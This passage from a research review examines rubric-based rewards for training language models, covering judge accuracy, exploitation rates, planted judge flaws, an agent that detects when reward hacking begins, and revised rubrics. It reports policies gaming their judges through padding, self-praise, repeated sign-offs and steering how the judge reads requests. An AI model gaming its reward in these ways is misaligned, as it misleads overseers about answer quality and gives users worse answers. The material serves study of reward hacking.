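No method was best on every test. Judges agreed about equally well with the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but attacks succeeded far more often against Inverse CAI. Roy and colleagues think their original rubrics were easy to attack partly because they were specific, which gave the attacker a precise target. The repairs, which included rules about what not to reward and caps on the score when something essential was missing, made attacks less successful but didn't make the rubrics better at predicting what people prefer.

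A separate repair raised that figure to 68.6% by dropping criteria that didn't favour the answers people chose. Length, for instance, can distinguish many pairs of answers, but people may prefer the longer answer only half the time. But a smaller judge predicted preferences less well with these rubrics than with no rubric.

The attack figures are approximate, because human annotators agreed with only 73% of the violations that the checking model flagged. The team also hasn't trained a policy on the repaired rubrics. Their attacker is given the criteria and a fixed number of attempts, while a policy usually receives only its score but can keep trying throughout training.

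### Early criteria or separate marks

A rubric usually fixes the criteria before the judge reads the answers and also splits one overall mark into several smaller ones. Only the first change corresponds to preregistration, so an experiment that makes both changes together can't show whether the lessons of preregistration research apply to AI training.

Splitting a judgment into parts can make a large difference by itself. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported an answer, with omissions counting against it. On one dataset, where the incomplete answers left out half of the material, judges who split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges who assessed it as a whole, presumably because checking what an answer says doesn't reveal what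 it leaves out. Judges who split the reference text and looked for each part in the answer were 12 to 21 points more accurate. A rubric is more like the second method because it lists what an answer should contain, so part of its advantage over free judging could come from splitting alone.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, came closest to isolating the effect of fixing criteria in advance. Their judge always evaluates answers criterion by criterion, but it writes the criteria either from the question alone or after seeing the two answers. When it wrote them from the question alone, it agreed with human preferences 86.2% of the time on one benchmark and 75.5% on another. When it wrote them after reading the answers and listing their differences, agreement rose to 90.7% and 82.3%, the opposite of what preregistration would suggest. The list of differences explains some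 of the gain, but criteria written after seeing the answers still did better without it, at 88.9% and 80.6%.

Criteria written after seeing the answers have an advantage when nobody is trying to influence them, because they can focus on where the answers differ. In training, the policy writes those answers, so it can influence the criteria. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that compared pairs of answers, the policy learned to write answers that changed how GPT-4.1 interpreted the user's request. Criteria fixed beforehand might have prevented this, but the experiment didn't include any. Jia and colleagues trained a policy with criteria written after seeing the answers, and it averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a conventional scoring model. They didn't train one with criteria written from the question alone.

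The training experiments can be sorted by when the judge got its criteria and how it gave its marks.

| | One overall mark | A mark for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria left until the judge reads the answers | Free judging in both July 2025 experiments | Jia and colleagues |
| Criteria fixed before the judge reads the answers | Gunjal and colleagues' best condition; Liu and colleagues' rubric test | Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum; Viswanathan and colleagues |

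The comparisons within the left-hand column hold splitting constant, but their results differ. Fixed criteria helped in the medical experiment and made little difference in the longer runs against gpt-oss-120b. Neither comparison isolates the effect of fixing the criteria, because the free judges never wrote any down, so the judges with a rubric also benefited from the thought that went into writing it. None of these teams trained policies under both conditions in the right-hand column.

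The missing experiment would test all four cells with the same policy, questions and judge. The judge would write its own criteria in every condition, without a reference answer, so that only the timing and the way of marking differed. Training would have to run long enough for the policy to start gaming the judge, and people who had seen none of the criteria would compare the final answers. If late criteria did better at first and then fell behind as the policy learned to influence them, that would be strong evidence for committing to criteria in advance. If timing made no difference even near the end of training, the advantage of rubrics over free judging would have to come from something else, such as having the judge write down its criteria.

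## Medical and science models trained against fixed rubrics

A model trained with a rubric can earn an undeserved score in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be bad. The July 2025 experiments couldn't separate these two causes. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured each one, using fixed rubrics for about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions.

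### Scoring an answer

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection in which language models wrote the criteria for each question. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

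Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The answer recommends cool running water, in plain language, but never mentions a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −4 | No | 4 |

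The answer earns 11 of the 14 available points, for a reward of 0.79. If it also ended with "look after yourself", a careless judge could mistakenly count this as advice on when to see a doctor, raising the reward to 1. If the answer instead added two pages on the history of burn treatment, the reward would stay at 0.79 even with a perfect judge, because of a flaw in the rubric, which has no criterion for padding.

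Every weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' data was positive, so the last criterion would be "does not recommend ice" with a weight of 4, which gives the same score.

### Two training judges and a panel

In each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and changed nothing else. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then scored the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's must therefore come from how the models applied the criteria.

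| | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Match with experts, medicine | Match with experts, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 95–97% | 96–97% | 80–81 | 79–81 |

For each panel member, the first two columns show agreement with the other two members. The last two columns show macro-F1 scores on a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising passes and recognising failures, and has a maximum of 100.

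The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel is therefore a useful check on the weak judge, but when the panel and the strong judge disagree, it isn't obvious which is right.

### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit. They called the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejected the exploitation rate:

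$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. The sums cover every criterion for 300 test questions.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

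Slower learning could explain much of the rise under the weak judge, so the rise doesn't prove that the policy was getting better at fooling it. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 20 new criteria in every interval, while the policy learns to meet 30 criteria properly in an early interval but only 10 in a later one. The share of new credits that are wrong then goes from 40% (20 of 50) to 67% (20 of 30).

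Scores on an outside test are better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gains while its training score kept rising. It still finished well above the untrained model. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it could miss some of the same faults as the training reward.

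Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper decline in newer Qwen3 models. The team also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on questions from outside the training data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score for the medical answers peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that was too strict by a constant amount would lower the whole curve but wouldn't make it turn downwards.

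These results support the second prediction, that the training judge's score will rise faster than the panel's on the same criteria, but mainly when the judge is weak. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, even though that judge also makes mistakes.

### How the judges misread criteria

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

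In 36.0% of cases, the judges had given credit for a requirement that was only partly met, although their instructions said to give credit only if every part was met. In 34.6%, they had credited something unstated, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29.4%, they had accepted a related point in place of the required one.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. So the policy doesn't seem to have learned new exploits as training went on. A developer could look for these errors in a small sample before training and reword the criteria that cause them.

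### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Asking three frontier models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They show the current policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

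$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big].$$

The logarithms are averaged over tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so long answers don't count for more. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to fit the rubric is less likely without it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

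Within each run, the gap and the panel's score were closely correlated (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-judge runs, both peaked midway through training, while the training judge's score was still rising. A developer who stopped training at the gap's peak would have had a panel score very close to the best one.

However, the gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble those the policy writes to satisfy the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap and the panel's score both kept improving until the end, but the panel members preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric.

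### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the opposite happened on 8.

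The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This was the run with the strong judge. With the weak judge, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. Even with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one in science, where training did the least harm. These results fit the third prediction, that a more accurate judge can't make up for anything the rubric leaves out.

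### What the rubric paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that these rubrics focused much more on what to include than on what to avoid. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults, such as false statements or invented details. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer about burns, but can't list every irrelevant or misleading thing it might contain.

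During training, the policy changed much as these weights would suggest. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a policy can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

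The longer answers also contained more false claims. But when Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, meeting more presence criteria was associated with more claims, both true and false, and had no correlation with the percentage that were false (−0.008). This suggests that much of the harm came from the policy making more claims, rather than from each claim becoming less reliable.

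All this evidence about the cause is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues also report smaller effects on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They say this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults. But that balance can't explain why quality fell less, because the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers to HealthBench questions grew much less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

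### Testing the cause

In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the reward. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics, but with a newer training judge. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubrics, then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Weighted rubric score | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
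|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria about faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric combined with the share of sentences that are necessary and correct | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The low weight on faults was probably not the main cause, because raising it didn't help enough. A criterion against invented details doesn't discourage padding, however much weight it has. The two general criteria did forbid padding, but they were a small part of a long rubric. They were also all-or-nothing, so an answer that had already failed them lost nothing more by adding another page. The last reward worked much better, probably because every unnecessary sentence lowered the score.

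The policy trained on the standard rubric wrote long responses and also repeated itself within them. When a user asked whether allergies cause coughing, it gave a reasonable answer and signed off with "Stay well!" It then began again under a new heading, listed the same medicines, signed off again and started a third version. The rubric did not penalize repetition, and each new version was another chance to meet a criterion the policy had missed.

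*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. When the reward is a sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. The researchers tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

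They then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, three times each, and checked the results against physicians' criteria that they hadn't used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The smaller model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. The larger model also lost about half its score on the held-out criteria.

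The researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the judge combined them.

| Smaller model | Score on held-out physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1% |
| Criteria added up | 26.0% |
| Criteria added up, with different weights | 25.3% |
| Criteria added up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1% |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all of them hold | 34.9% |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7% |

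Grouping the criteria or giving one overall score recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so adding up the criteria is probably part of the cause but can't be all of it. The result for a single score also agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a policy did better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score.

For the science model, the researchers also reworded each criterion more clearly while keeping its weight. In the two runs they reported, this raised the trained model's score for appropriate answers by about 2 points, which could be chance. This weakly supports the fourth prediction, that clearer wording alone won't reliably improve the trained model.

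### Whether judges without the rubric are a better standard

So far, the case that training made the answers worse has relied heavily on judges who didn't see the rubric, and they may be wrong. Without a rubric listing the facts a good medical answer should contain, a judge may overlook a missing warning and prefer the shorter answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges also had, in effect, a short, general rubric of their own. Their instructions listed five qualities to rate, including conciseness and relevance, which both count against padding. They also required a long answer with several errors to score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The experiment therefore compares fixed criteria that mostly reward coverage with fixed criteria that also penalise excess.

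The wording of a judge's instructions can reverse a result. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge some of their policies again using another team's instructions. One policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 21% to 89%, and another's rose from 14% to 65%. They left out the policy trained on the standard rubric because it had done so badly the first time, so nobody knows whether the new instructions would have reversed its result too.

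*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges from different companies to compare trained and untrained models in four fields. The table leaves out ties and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's verdict.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
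| Writing | 0% | 1% |

On science tasks, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently rated the extra material as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Either verdict could be reasonable, depending on whether the reader wants a survey or a quick explanation. On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained model.

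The case is strongest in medicine because it doesn't depend only on rubric-free judges. Physicians wrote their criteria independently of the training rubrics, and scores on the physicians' criteria fell in every run. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this scoring, but on a separate set of answers it agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The repeated runs also address a weakness of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, which trained only one model in each condition. Still, no physician compared the trained and untrained models' answers in any of these studies.

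The third prediction therefore holds well in medicine, is uncertain in science and fails in writing, at least for these rubrics and judges. The researchers don't know why writing improved. They suggest a writing policy may work the extra material into a piece instead of adding it at the end.

None of these studies tested the first prediction, because none trained a policy with a free judge. The closest was a version of Ryu and colleagues' experiment in which the training judge gave one overall preference, based on rubric coverage, necessity and correctness. That policy beat the untrained model 65.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the policy trained on the standard rubric, although it met fewer of the criteria. The policy did better with a judge that had more freedom than one that ticks off a list, but that judge's standards were also close to those GPT-5.4 used in the final comparison.

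### Planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's flaws a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang and colleagues could tell because they planted the flaw themselves, by adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature to a clean rubric score between 0 and 1. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total but recorded the score and the bonus separately.

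They placed the start of reward hacking at the first step where the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve definitions of "clearly" and "common" and used the step that came up most often.

| Feature that earned the bonus | First step of hacking, instruction following | First step of hacking, medicine |
|---|---|---|
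| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Kind or reassuring phrases | None seen | 68 |
| A rigid three-part structure | 301 | None seen |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The policy took longest to exploit self-praise. Early in training, answers that praised themselves were less likely to do well on the clean score, so the rubric discouraged the habit even though the bonus rewarded it. The words and kind phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy learned to use them much sooner. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern may help explain why padding is such a problem in medicine. A longer answer often meets more criteria, so the rubric encourages the policy to write more.

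The bonus also did lasting harm. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, lower than the untrained model. The two models rewarded for particular words or kind phrases kept a little of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to find when the hacking started from the training log. The agent had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when the exploitation began. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on the same task, depending on the underlying model. Simpler monitors that checked 16 evenly spaced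 points missed three of the six cases.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features, such as repeated use of the word "empower", were also easy to recognise once noticed. A policy that had learned to meet only half of each two-part criterion would leave no such catchphrase in the log. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler cases may need stronger outside evaluation or human auditors.

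## Rubrics revised during training

Once every answer meets a criterion, the policy can learn nothing more from it. A rubric written before training also can't cover faults that appear only later, such as the repeated sign-offs in the medical runs. Several teams have therefore let the criteria change during training. But whoever changes them has usually seen the answers, much like a scientist who chooses an analysis after looking at the data.

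### Fixing the rule for changes

Developers can leave the criteria open and still commit to a rule for changing them. Some economists similarly state in their plans how they will treat missing data before they know which data will be missing.

Such a rule doesn't remove bias, but it can make the bias possible to calculate. If a researcher registers a plan to test a useless treatment only on the sex that shows the larger difference, the false-positive rate is still just under 10%. But readers now know how the researcher will choose the test, and can ask for a stricter threshold $\alpha$ that solves

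$$1-(1-\alpha)^2 = 0.05.$$

The answer is about 0.025, which brings the false-positive rate back to 5%.

No such correction is possible if the rule is to ask a language model for better criteria, because nobody can write down in advance what the model will propose. The training methods differ in how much they leave to the model, what it sees before it proposes criteria, and what has to happen before its proposal is adopted.

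### Comparing current answers with earlier ones

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with rubrics written by people in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers to the same question, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria with weights. After comparing eight pairs and removing duplicates, the method added about eight new criteria to the rubric, keeping all the human-written ones. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the answers with the longer rubric.

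One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that also makes an irrelevant remark about acid gets the same nine points, so the scores miss a difference that comparing the two answers reveals.

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with an inequality. Let $g_U$ be the average update the policy would get from the complete set of true criteria, $g_R$ the update it gets from the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the true criteria that the rubric lacks. Then

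$$\|g_U-g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total missing weight. The possible error is smaller when less weight is missing. But the proof assumes that everything already in the rubric belongs there. A mistaken criterion with weight $v$ can increase the last factor by as much as $v$, so the inequality supports revision only if the new criteria are right.

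In one chemistry question, the user wanted to make a compound from glyoxal. A useful new criterion required the answer to stay in one language, presumably because some answers had switched halfway through. A more questionable one accepted a different starting material if it was cheaper or safer by a large enough margin, although the human rubric required glyoxal. The human criterion still counted, so a plan without glyoxal would lose five points, but it could now regain four. This change resembles the reinterpretation that makes criteria drift worrying in human graders.

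The table compares policies trained with different rewards. The first three columns show scores for policies trained on general questions, and the last shows scores for policies trained on science questions.

| Reward in training | Human criteria on new questions | Arena-Hard wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free judge | 58.8 | 51.0 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
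| Fixed rubric by o3-mini | 58.8 | 51.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Fixed rubric by people | 61.0 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 51.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from comparing the policy with its previous version | 63.2 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Adding criteria from comparisons beat the fixed human rubric on every measure, but the gains were modest. The headline improvement of about 8 points in AlpacaEval wins shrinks to 2.4 points when adjusted for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was about four questions out of 198.

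The criteria in the fourth row were based on single answers from the untrained model, so a developer could have written them before training began. They led to nearly the same score on the human criteria as the comparisons did, but to worse results on the other tests. A developer who reads a trial batch and then freezes the rubric may therefore get part of the benefit of revising it continually.

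### Research agents and changing facts

Rubrics for research questions have a further problem, because a good answer may depend on facts the rubric's author doesn't know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for each question from the results of a web search, and these criteria stayed in the rubric throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all the current answers and the searches behind them, and proposed criteria for strengths or faults the rubric missed.

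Some of those faults would have been hard to foresee. In a demonstration with a single question asking for a survey paper, some answers contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against this, and the code became less common. The same process can penalise an agent for copying its sources word for word to make its citations look accurate.

The number of criteria would otherwise grow without limit, so the system keeps only those whose scores vary most between answers and drops any on which every answer scores the same. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of answers meet, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.5 if half the answers meet the criterion, and 0.24 if one answer in sixteen fails it. A criterion about a trivial difference can therefore replace one that catches a rare but dangerous mistake. A criterion that has eliminated a fault is also dropped,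 since no answer now fails it, and the fault could then return and go uncorrected until GPT-4.1 detects it again. The criteria from the initial search are exempt from this rule.

Shao and colleagues found that training without the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three outside benchmarks by up to 2 points, and that the gap widened as training continued. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, criteria based on a web search beat criteria written from the model's own knowledge by 1.1 points. So some of the benefit of new information is available before training starts.

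Changing the criteria also makes the reward a poor record of progress, because 70% at step 100 and 70% at step 2,000 are scores on different tests. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores within a run, but comparing rewards between runs could be misleading. Of the two policies they compared, the one that started without any example reports had the higher training reward but did far worse on the outside benchmarks.

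### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits changes more tightly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts, with eight scripts for each request. A criterion could be replaced only if all eight scripts got full marks on it, and no more than three criteria could change at once. Each replacement kept the old criterion's maximum score, so the weights stayed the same.

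This rule follows from the way the policy learns. The training algorithm doesn't use a script's reward $r_i$ directly, but its advantage over the other scripts in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

A criterion on which every script gets full marks adds the same amount to every $r_i$, which the subtraction removes, so replacing it loses no training signal in that update. A criterion on which every script does badly has no effect either, but the rule keeps it because it may be a requirement the policy hasn't learned to meet. This prevents one way developers could evade the rubric, by dropping the criteria on which the model does badly.

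One update concerned a ghost story. All eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for, so the criterion that checked for those elements could change. GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and proposed a criterion about whether the ending explains the earlier events. A separate judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, then rescored the scripts. Tian and colleagues describe four of the results. To see the effect on training, suppose that these four were the whole group, that the criterion was worth 2 points out of 10, and that each script had earned 6 of the other 8 points.

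| Script | How the ending explains earlier events | Old criterion | New criterion | Reward before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It accounts for the clues | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.41 |
| R1 | Incompletely | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| R6 | Incompletely | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| R4 | The ghost is a fear of failure, which leaves the supernatural events unexplained | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.41 |

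Before the change, all four advantages were zero, so the policy learned nothing. Afterwards, training made scripts like R0 more likely and scripts like R4 less likely. The new criterion stayed in the rubric for the next time that request came up.

On twelve fixed measures of script quality, the fixed rubrics scored 72.0 out of 100, and all three versions of the revised rubrics scored higher. The best version, in which new criteria could only penalise a fault seen in the current scripts, scored 75.8. A version that rewarded desirable qualities scored 74.0, and a mixture of both scored 74.6. All scores are averages over four training runs.

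GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, so the gain could reflect that model's preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the training, also preferred the scripts from the revised rubrics. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs without knowing which rubrics had produced which script, and overall they preferred the same scripts. A majority chose the script from the revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubrics in 13, and the rest were tied or unresolved. The test was small, and the students were computer scientists rather than scriptwriters, but it is the best evidence in these studies that people found answers better when the rubrics were revised.

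When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to scripts, it did slightly worse than fixed rubrics (70.4). As a competing team, they may not have got the best performance from the method, and a ghost story contains few facts for an agent to look up. The adapted method also added new criteria to the total, so the original ones made up a smaller share of the reward.

Replacing a criterion could also let the policy forget it. Tian and colleagues checked by sampling fresh scripts for 940 updates and scoring them on the old criteria. Halfway through training, 87% of scripts still met all the replaced criteria, and 90% did at the end. The fall from 100% isn't good evidence of forgetting. The rule replaces criteria when all eight scripts happen to succeed, so a fresh set would usually do a little worse even if the policy had forgotten nothing.

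In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of a single revision. They continued training two otherwise identical copies of a partly trained policy, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric shared by all requests of the same type. The copy trained with the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after twenty. This result and the widening gap in DR Tulu modestly support the fifth prediction, that a revised rubric does better in long runs.

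### Training the rubric's author

Some teams also train the model that writes the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the rubric model together so that the criteria continue to distinguish between answers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the rubric model receives the competing answers before it generates criteria. For one physics question, the untrained model's criteria called for the answer letter to appear five times and gave two answers the same score. The trained model's criteria addressed the physical quantities used in the answers and ranked the better one first.

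A criterion that tells answers apart is only useful if the difference matters. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that its criteria became more specific during training, and the share that were only labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%. For a problem about a rectangle, the later rubric named the substitution $y = 24 - x$. A judge can easily check whether an answer uses it, but a student who solved the problem another way could lose marks.

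### Changes that ignore the answers

Developers can vary the reward during training without anyone choosing the changes in response to the model's answers. In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues kept the rubric's text fixed but left a random 30% or 50% of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable. This is meant to keep the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count. The question's number and the training step determine which criteria are left out, so anyone with the code could check that nobody chose them.

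The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600, for policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Test and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best score at any step without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
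| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 3 points on the medical test and 7 on the science test. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science model still fell more than 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Stopping training at the right moment without dropout would have given a better model in every row, but finding that moment requires a stronger judge.

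Dropout also can't add criteria, so a rubric that doesn't penalise padding still won't after half its criteria are removed. Near-duplicates weaken the method too. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

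### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a second team led by a different Yang, looked for missing criteria before training. One AI agent wrote a bad answer that met every criterion, another confirmed that the answer had a serious fault, and a third revised the rubric. They kept the revision only if it lowered the bad answer's score and a reviewing agent approved it. They could repeat this for up to seven rounds, after which the rubric stayed fixed.

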